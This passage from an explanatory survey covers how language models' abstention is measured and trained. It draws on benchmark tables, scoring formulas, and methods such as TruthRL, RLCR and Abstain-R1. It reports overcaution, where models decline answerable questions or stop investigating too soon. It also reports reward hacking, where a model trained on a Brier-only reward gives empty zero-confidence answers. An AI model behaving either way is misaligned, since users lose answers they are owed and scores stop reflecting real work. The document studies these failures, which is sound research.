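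Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct answer is listed. That is too strict, since a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to abstain. Astra answered only 37% of these questions, but the published rates imply that it got about nine in ten of those right. With one point deducted for each error, Astra would score about 31 points per hundred questions and Sol about 15. Astra probably still abstained on many questions it could have answered. Even though it abstained often, it chose a wrong option 26% of the time when the correct one was missing. No Arctic specialist checked the questions, and some of the answer keys may be wrong.

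In *EarthRecord* (2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues gave 12 models four decades of satellite data on 56 sites, with software to analyse it. Twelve of the 238 questions covered periods with too few clear observations to support an answer. Others asked for quantities the models could compute from the data, or asked what had happened on the ground, such as whether a forest had burned. Each model attempted every question three times.

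| Model | Abstained, insufficient evidence (of 36 attempts) | Abstained, what happened on the ground (%) | Abstained, computable quantities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 33 | 39.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

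Ten of the 12 models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 attempts where the evidence was insufficient. For Qwen 3.7 Flash, this is weak evidence that it recognised those questions as undecidable, because it also abstained on almost half of the computable questions. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra clearly distinguished between kinds of question, but they declined many answerable questions about events on the ground. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol recognised the undecidable questions almost as reliably while declining far fewer answerable questions.

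When the three cautious models abstained on questions about the ground, they had typically used the software only two or three times and had usually opened no images. When they answered the questions that required mapping a change from images, they were right in 85% to 98% of attempts. If a model can investigate, its answer of "insufficient evidence" may mean only that it stopped investigating too soon.

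Zhang and colleagues also ran the test without the satellite data, to measure how much the models could answer from general knowledge of each region. Opus 5.5 still got 66% of the questions about the ground right in all three attempts. Astra got 59% right without the data and 55% with it. A correct answer on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the model used the evidence, and having the evidence can lower a model's score if it leads the model to abstain.

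These results do not fit a general claim that models resist abstaining. It holds for particular models on particular tasks, such as Gemini 3 Flash on the satellite questions, whereas Astra needed a reason to keep looking on the same questions. Opus 5 abstained on 41% of the Arctic questions when the correct answer was listed, yet accepted 19 of the 20 impossible beams. Terra 5.6 was the best at spotting ambiguous questions about painkillers in the test by Kousar and colleagues, but almost never abstained on the Arctic ones. The tasks differ in difficulty, wording and how they offer the option to abstain, so the comparisons cannot show which difference matters, but they show that a model's abstention rate on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

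## How calibrated abstention is scored, and where models stand

A model's abstention rate doesn't show whether it abstained on the right questions. To check that, a tester also needs the answers the model withheld. Suppose a model must give its best answer to each of ten questions and state its confidence as a percentage. It then chooses to submit only the answers with confidence above 50%, the threshold for λ = 1.

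| Question | Confidence (%) | Best answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | right | answers |
| 2 | 90 | right | answers |
| 3 | 90 | right | answers |
| 4 | 90 | wrong | answers |
| 5 | 70 | right | answers |
| 6 | 70 | right | answers |
| 7 | 70 | wrong | answers |
| 8 | 40 | right | abstains |
| 9 | 40 | wrong | abstains |
| 10 | 40 | wrong | abstains |

The model's best answer is right for six of the ten questions. It submits seven of these ten answers, five right and two wrong, so at λ = 1 it earns 5 − 2 = 3 points, or 30 per hundred questions.

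### Precision and recall of abstention

The precision of abstention is the share of abstentions where the model's best answer would have been wrong. Here it is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Recall is the share of wrong best answers that the model withheld, which is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

A model can easily reach 100% on either precision or recall alone. One that always abstains has perfect recall, and one that abstains only on question 10 has perfect precision. Testers often combine the two in a harmonic mean, known as F1, but this can still overrate a useless model. A model that abstains on all ten questions has a precision of 40% and a recall of 100%, which gives it an F1 of 57%, the same as the model in the table.

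Precision also penalizes good decisions that turn out badly. The model was only 40% sure of its answer to question 8, so it was right to abstain at this threshold, but the abstention counts against it because the answer happened to be correct. Ignorance also raises precision, and a model that knows nothing scores 100% whichever questions it skips.

Tests with unanswerable questions usually count an abstention as correct if the question is unanswerable, whatever the model would have answered. By that measure, Nemotron's recall on the fact-checking claims of Pavlíček and colleagues was 93%, because it abstained on 42 of the 45 unanswerable claims. Its precision was 19%, because only 42 of its 218 abstentions were on unanswerable claims.

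### The risk-coverage curve

Changing the confidence threshold on the same ten questions changes both coverage and risk, the share of submitted answers that are wrong. If the model submits every answer, coverage is 100% and risk is 40%. If it submits only answers above 50% confidence, coverage falls to 70% and risk to 29%. Above 80% confidence, coverage is 40% and risk is 25%. These three points form the model's risk-coverage curve. If its confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, the curve would stay at about 40%.

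The curve depends only on the order of the confidence figures. Replacing 90%, 70% and 40% with 99%, 98% and 97% would leave it unchanged, but a user who trusted the new figures and set a threshold of 95% would receive all four wrong answers. The curve therefore measures what a developer could achieve by picking a threshold for the model, not how well the model abstains on its own.

A single point on the curve is easy to game, because a model that answers one easy question correctly and skips the rest has a risk of zero. Comparing whole curves avoids this, but the comparison then reflects how much each model knows as well as how well it judges which of its answers are right. A model that gets nine out of ten questions right has a risk of 10% when it answers everything, which is lower than any risk the model in the table can reach, even if it can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

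### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. In the table, the model is right on 75% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence, 67% of those with 70%, and 33% of those with 40%. The calibration error is

(4 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.033 + 3 × 0.067) / 10 = 0.09.

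A model can bring its calibration error to zero by stating its average accuracy every time. If it gets six of the ten answers right and claims to be 60% sure of each, its confidence matches its accuracy, but the figure doesn't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. The error also depends on how the answers are grouped. In a wide group, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. With only three or four answers in a group, as here, much of the gap could be luck.

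The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. It gives a model less reason to state its average accuracy as its confidence for every answer. The squared gaps for the ten answers add up to 2.19, which gives a score of 0.219. Stating 60% every time would give a worse score of 0.24.

The Brier score also rewards honesty about each answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is

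p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model can remove only the first term, by stating its true probability. The second depends on how uncertain the answer is. In the table, miscalibration accounts for only about 0.011 of the 0.219, and almost all of the rest would remain even if the three confidence levels had each matched its group's accuracy.

A useless model can still get a perfect Brier score. If it gives an absurd answer to every question and states 0% confidence each time, its Brier score and calibration error are both zero, the best possible value. Both measures also ignore how a model acts on its confidence, so neither would have detected the rigidity that Wang and colleagues found.

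The next table compares the model with two crude strategies. The calibration error and Brier score use all ten best answers, including the three the model withheld.

| Measure | The model | Always abstains | Answers everything at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of abstention | 67% | 40% | undefined |
| Recall of abstention | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Coverage | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Risk | 29% | undefined | 40% |
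| Calibration error | 0.09 | undefined | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.219 | undefined | 0.24 |
| Points per hundred questions at λ = 1 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

### How AA-Omniscience works

Many of these measures require a model's stated confidence or the answers it held back, and public leaderboards often have neither. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, can be scored from the responses alone. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics.

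An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, aiming for ones that only an expert could answer. It discarded or rewrote any that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the agent revised it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The developers also tested the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough.

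The tested model gets no documents and no search tool. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response. In one example, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. The grader marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain without checking a source, the grader marks the response as not attempted.

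If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the net score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The score runs from −100 to 100 and sets λ = 1, with partial answers treated like abstentions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested. They add that no real model came close to abstaining on every question, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of them.

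The instructions don't quite match the scoring. The threshold at λ = 1 is 50%, but few people would call 55% "confident", so a model that follows the wording and withholds its 55% answers will score lower on average than if it gave them.

### What the hallucination rate measures

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is

i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct. Because it leaves out correct answers, it does not measure what share of the model's answers are wrong. Multiplying it by 1 minus the accuracy gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

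Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% in 2025. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which for Haiku were 84% of the total. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, more than it answered correctly, even though its hallucination rate was among the lowest in the test. Leaving out partial answers, about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong.

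A model's hallucination rate can rise as it learns more, even if it makes no more errors. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't get right, which is 20/60, or 33%. If a new version learns the answers to 20 of the questions that the old one skipped, it gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and the rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, even though the new version is more useful.

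The rate can also fall for the wrong reasons, and even a very low rate doesn't show how much a model knows. A model that always abstains has a rate of zero, and vague answers can lower the rate by turning some errors into partial answers, which count in the denominator but not the numerator. Late in the life of the original version, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

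### From three models above zero to a top score of 54

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes all the others as more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The questions were chosen to be hard for the models of the time, so the results don't show how the models do on everyday questions. Gemini 3 Pro soon became the fourth model above zero with a score of 13, mainly because it was more accurate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

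By September 2026 the leading models scored above 40 on the same version of the test. The figures below for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The column of wrong answers is calculated from the two columns before it, so rounding can change its values by about a point.

| Model | Date | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Net score |
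|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16 | 26 | 22 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39 | 81 | 49 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36 | 48 | 31 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 67 | 73 | 24 | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 63 | 51 | 19 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Sep 2026 | 50 | 15 | 8 | 42 |

Most of Anthropic's progress came from improving its models' knowledge. Compared with Claude 4.1 Opus, Fable 5.1 answered 31 percentage points more of the questions correctly and about 7 points fewer wrongly, yet its hallucination rate was much higher. It was more likely to guess when it couldn't answer correctly, but there were so many fewer of those questions that it made fewer errors overall. Google's Argon had a smaller gain in accuracy but made only about a quarter as many errors as Claude 4.1 Opus.

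The trade-off is clearer in a smaller upgrade, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 1.8 percentage points more of the questions correctly and about 1.8 more incorrectly, so its net score was the same. If an error lost three times as many points as a correct answer earned, Fable 5.1 would score 3 to 4 points lower than Fable 5.

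In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. Version 1.1 has a new public set, and across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated and differed by 0.2 points on average. If models later start doing better on the public questions, that would suggest that developers had trained on them.

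According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. These standings leave out two models released in November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 ranks first on the company's broader Intelligence Index.

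Small gaps between these scores mean little. The test has 3,000 questions, and chance in which questions were chosen gives each score a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points. The Claude scores also come from more than one model, because requests that trigger a safety filter go to a different Claude model. In the September tests of Fable 5.1, these substitute models produced about 4% of the text across the whole Intelligence Index.

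### Two models with the same net score

In the November 2026 figures for version 1.1, Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70.0%, while Argon has an accuracy of 48.3% and a hallucination rate of 4.3%. Fable fails to answer 31.6% of the questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 70% of those, which is 22.1% of all questions. Argon fails to answer 51.7% correctly and gives a wrong answer to 4.3% of those, which is 2.2% of all questions. Fable therefore gives wrong answers about ten times as often across all questions, although its hallucination rate is about 16 times Argon's.

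The next table gives the scores at four penalties. It also includes Carbon, whose accuracy of about 59% and error rate of about 5% follow from its net score and hallucination rate.

| Penalty λ | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 48 | 59 |
| 1 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 42 | 45 |
| 9 | −131 | 28 | 18 |

With no penalty for errors, Fable scores 20 points higher than Argon. The two are practically tied at λ = 1, and at λ = 3 Fable scores 40 points lower than Argon and barely better than a model that never answers.

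The tie at λ = 1 has a simple explanation. Compared with Argon, Fable gets about 20 more questions in every hundred right and about 20 more wrong. Choosing Fable over Argon is like accepting 40 extra answers, half of which are wrong. That is a good bargain if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, and a bad one otherwise. The exact break-even point is

λ = (68.4 − 48.3) / (22.1 − 2.2) = 1.01.

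Someone looking for leads that they will check anyway might reasonably prefer Fable, but someone who will act on an answer without checking it, for instance about a drug dose, should prefer Argon. Carbon beats both of these tied models when the penalty for an error is between about 0.6 and 4.4. It loses to Fable at lower penalties and to Argon at higher ones.

The same thing happened in September with figures from the original test. GPT-6 Astra scored 43 and Argon 42, but at λ = 3 they would have scored roughly 5 and 27.

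These calculations assume that a model would give the same answers whatever the penalty. A model that raised its confidence threshold for answering when the penalty for errors rose would do better than the table suggests, and Fable has far more room to improve this way than Argon because it makes far more errors. How much it would gain depends on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which can't be determined from the published figures. Most models that researchers have tested with stated penalties adjusted very little.

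Artificial Analysis uses a different weighting in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Argon scores about 9.6 of the possible 15 points and Fable about 8.3, so Argon is clearly ahead instead of tied. A model that always abstained would score 5. The 5% component also has the flaw described above, since a model that learns new facts can score lower on it without making more errors.

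Any ranking of these models therefore depends on a penalty, stated or not, which is a good reason to use Ravikumar's range of thresholds.

### How SimpleQA and FACTS treat unattempted questions

OpenAI's SimpleQA also sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its combined measure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the attempted ones. If c and i are the percentages right and wrong, this works out as

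F = 2c / (100 + c + i).

If partial answers are counted as not attempted, the AA-Omniscience figures give Fable an F-score of 72% and Argon 64%. An abstention is better than an error on this measure, because only a wrong answer increases the denominator. But the penalty for errors is mild enough that an extra answer raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. That threshold is 36% for Fable and 32% for Argon, so the F-score encourages more guessing than the net score, whose threshold is 50% for every model.

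The SimpleQA paper also suggested scoring models by their average points, with a penalty for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues built on this idea for AA-Omniscience and set the penalty at one point.

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding treats non-answers more harshly. Models respond to a request using a long document, and other models judge whether the document supports the response. A model could easily pass such a test by writing very little, since an empty reply contains no false claims. The judges therefore first disqualify any response that doesn't properly address the request, and it counts as inaccurate. This makes sense when the document contains the answer, but it also means that an unhelpful "I don't know" scores the same as a fabrication, as it does under right-or-wrong scoring.

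## How training can reward abstention

A scoring rule that credits abstention can also serve as a training reward. Before researchers tried this with reinforcement learning, they used the simpler method of fine-tuning models on examples of saying "I don't know".

### Learning from examples

R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) both begin by testing a model on questions with known answers. The researchers attach an admission of uncertainty to the questions the model gets wrong, then fine-tune the model on the whole set. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) point out in *Abstain-R1* that teaching models to abstain on questions beyond their knowledge makes the remaining answers more accurate but yields fewer correct answers overall.

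R-Tuning's main weakness is that its labels reflect which questions the model could answer before training. If a model fails a question because it misreads search results, and training fixes that, the old label still teaches it to abstain on a question it can now answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version of R-Tuning for comparison. They sampled 256 answers to each question and changed the target to "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong. Under this rule, a question keeps its normal answer even if only one of the 256 is right, so fine-tuning teaches the model to assert something it hardly ever gets right.

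This version of R-Tuning also generalized poorly to other subjects. Llama 3.1 8B originally solved 83% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but after R-Tuning on factual questions it abstained on 91% of the problems. Some of that abstention may have been justified. When the model was instead fine-tuned on the same questions without any "I don't know" labels, it solved only 16% of the problems, so both fine-tuned models had probably lost much of their ability to solve them.

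### Three-way rewards

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated labels because it scores new attempts by the current model. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and trains with GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same question. The table uses the earlier example of eight attempts to show how adding abstention as a third outcome changes each response's advantage.

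| Response | Attempts | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward | Advantage, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.58 | +0.30 |

Training now makes "I don't know" more likely on this question. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's average reward is below zero. With an error penalty of λ, that happens when λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of right ones, or equivalently, when the fraction of the model's answers that are right is below λ/(1 + λ). The reward therefore applies the confidence threshold to each question without requiring the model to state a probability.

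(Wei and colleagues describe any group that contains a right answer as one that penalises abstention. That is too strong, since this group contains two right answers and still favours abstaining.)

The models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B when it also received documents from a search. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from the total.

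| Method | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38 | 54 | 8 | −16 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41 | 59 | 0 | −18 |
| R-Tuning | 40 | 49 | 11 | −9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52 | 48 | 0 | 5 |
| Three-way reward | 44 | 19 | 37 | 26 |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. If the models differed only in when they abstained, roughly one in five of the added abstentions replaced a right answer. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

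Wei and colleagues also tried combining the reward with labels made before training. On questions labelled unknown, abstaining earned 1 point and any other response lost 1, so a model that had since learned the answer lost a point for giving it. The average net score fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the outdated labels, which is plausible, though a difference this small could have other causes.

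The paper compares rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining and concludes that 0 is best. Its figures for CRAG show that the best reward depends on the scoring method.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 31 | −23 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37 | −2 |
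| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 35 | 3 |

Wei and colleagues judged the models at λ = 1, which matches a training reward of 0 for abstaining. When an error loses three points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining does best.

### A different model for each penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* uses the same kind of reward with an adjustable error penalty, λ, and calls the method Reinforced Hesitation. The paper argues for putting the penalty into training because models responded little to it in a prompt. In the experiment, 11 frontier models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received three sets of questions with prompts that stated penalties of 1 to 100 points for errors.

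None of the models abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions, with or without a warning, although "I don't know" was one of the listed options. They got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, even a 6% error rate loses about 5 points per question on average. The exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o responded most strongly there, abstaining on 5% of questions without a warning and 21% at a penalty of 100.

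In one mathematics problem with a 5-point penalty, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question gave a salary increase for only one of two people and that the safest reply was "I don't know". It drafted that reply, then added "But if forced to choose..." and gave a wrong figure, although nothing required it to choose.

The training experiments began with logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, each of five inhabitants makes a claim such as "Henry is a knave". The researchers trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles, changing only λ between copies.

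With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on roughly 5% to 15% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, the model was right more than 99% of the time when it answered. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

No single version was best for every purpose. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when errors lost nothing and −2.36 when errors lost 20 points, while the λ = 10 model still averaged 0.56 when errors lost 20 points. But the λ = 10 model also abstained on puzzles it could probably have solved. On one, the unpenalised model was right in every attempt, while the λ = 10 model abstained in 72% of attempts and was right in the rest.

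Puzzles with exact solutions are a convenient test, so the researchers repeated the experiment with competition mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter model. The last column of the table shows how often the unpenalised model solved the problems that each model mostly skipped.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Unpenalised model's accuracy on skipped problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
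| 0 | 0% | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | not applicable |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 41 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 55 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 75 |

A penalty of 1 point removed almost half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than 1 percentage point. In every row, the unpenalised model's accuracy on the skipped problems is below the threshold, so abstaining on them was better on average. But at λ = 10, a user would lose many answers that were probably right.

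Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute. *Honesty over Accuracy* also trained a single model with the penalty stated in each prompt, but that model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried a similar method without success. Its trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold.

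He and colleagues, whose model did learn to respond, trace such failures partly to the step in GRPO that rescales rewards. That cannot explain the weak response in *Honesty over Accuracy*, which used a variant without that step. Their second explanation, which fits this result better, is that a few wrong answers at high thresholds can outweigh everything the model learns at low ones, because the matching penalty rises from 9 points at a threshold of t = 0.9 to 99 points at t = 0.99.

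He and colleagues multiply all the rewards at a given threshold t by (1 − t)^b. At t = 0.9 and b = 1, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The ratio is still 1 to 9, so the threshold is unchanged. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training, which keeps the contrast between thresholds strong at first and prevents large penalties from dominating later.

### Rewards for stated confidence

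Instead of learning when to abstain, a model can learn to answer every question and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer, an analysis of its doubts and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

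R = c − (q − c)².

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. Suppose the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. The table shows the reward for different levels of reported confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
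| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.20 |

The model earns the highest average reward by honestly reporting its probability of being right. If that probability is p and the model reports q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

That second property is easy to lose. With the Brier term alone, an answer that has a 40% chance of being right, and is given with 40% confidence, scores −0.24 on average, while an absurd answer given with zero confidence scores 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and ended up with perfect calibration and no right answers. Adding the correctness term does not fix this for every scoring rule. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the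 Brier term, the 40% answer scores about −0.27 on average, still less than the absurd answer. In a simple guessing task, a model trained with the logarithmic version gave an invalid answer almost every time. Training on real questions did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with the Brier version.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the 20,000 training examples and both from another third. They still graded the model against the original answer, so training favored reporting low confidence when evidence was missing, even though no example was labeled "unanswerable".

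On questions with all their evidence, the model trained with RLCR and the one trained with a right-or-wrong reward were almost equally accurate, at 62.1% and 63.0%. Their calibration errors were 0.03 and 0.37. The RLCR model gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the other model. Part of the gap arose because the other model had not been trained to state its confidence and was asked for it only at the end. The benefit was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the right-or-wrong reward.

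Damani and colleagues criticize three-way rewards for teaching a model only whether its confidence is above one threshold, so it never learns to distinguish 55% confidence from 95%. They also argue that once a model has learned to abstain on hard questions, it may stop attempting them and so never discover how to solve them.

The first criticism follows from the reward. The evidence offered for it comes from a model trained with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. Its calibration error was 0.31, close to that of the model rewarded only for being right or wrong. But to measure this, the researchers told the model never to abstain and asked it for a confidence figure, which it had not learned to give.

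Their results give little support to the second criticism. When they told the three-way model to answer everything, it got 62.1% of the questions right, the same as RLCR. On other test sets it was about 2 points behind. If abstaining had stopped it from learning to solve hard questions, the gap should have been larger, at least on a task where it could learn much by trying. Mathematics may be different, since a model often has to fail at a problem many times before it finds a method that works.

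A confidence score leads to abstention only when it is paired with a threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained an RLCR-style model on the competition mathematics problems and withheld its answers when its confidence fell below the threshold for each penalty λ. It then compared the scores with those of Reinforced Hesitation models trained on the same penalties. The two methods practically tied with no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation led by 1.5 points per hundred questions at λ = 1, about 4 points at λ = 2 and λ = 5, and 19 points at λ = 10.

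The developers of the specialised method designed this test, which compares five specialised models with one general one. The RLCR-style model gave almost identical results at thresholds of 67% and 83%, so it must rarely have stated a confidence between them. At 91%, it withheld more than half of its answers, and most of the withheld answers were right. A developer could adjust the threshold to fit the confidence figures the model uses, which might recover some of the loss.

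### Rewards for saying what is missing

All these rewards require each question to have an answer to check against. Abstain-R1 deals with questions that have none because they omit a fact or rest on a false premise. One example is a problem that requires the value of x² + y but gives only an equation that determines x. In a useful abstention, the model would tell the user that y is undefined.

Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The reward for each response includes 1 point for following the required format.

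| Question | Response | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | anything else | 0 |

A second small model decides whether the explanation matches a reference.

This reward trains the model to recognise unanswerable questions, but it also discourages the model from admitting ignorance about answerable ones, because a wrong answer to those scores higher than "I don't know". A model that is sure a question has an answer, but doesn't know what it is, should therefore guess.

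The model usually cannot be sure whether a question is answerable. Let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable and s the probability that the model can explain why. If the model has no chance of solving the question, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when u(0.3 + 0.7s) > 1 − u. It should therefore abstain when u is above 50% if it is sure to explain why the question is unanswerable, but only when u is above 77% if it cannot explain why.

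Training had a large effect on Liang and colleagues' own test, which draws on the same collections as the fine-tuning examples.

| Version | Right, answerable (%) | Abstained, answerable (%) | Abstained, unanswerable (%) | Right explanation, unanswerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
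| Fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Full training | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Full training, no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |

The full method abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, which abstained on 52%. It also declined to answer 20% of the answerable ones, compared with 8.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Much of the improvement required no training, since five examples in the prompt raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%.

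The model needed the worked examples to learn to explain its abstentions. Reinforcement learning alone taught it to abstain, but it could rarely say why, presumably because it produced too few correct explanations to learn from the reward. Without the −1 penalty (last row), the model declined more than a third of the answerable questions. Reducing the penalty to −0.5 gave slightly worse results on both answerable and unanswerable questions, even though a smaller penalty might leave some room for honest ignorance while still discouraging the model from declining questions it could answer.

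### Where the rewards break down

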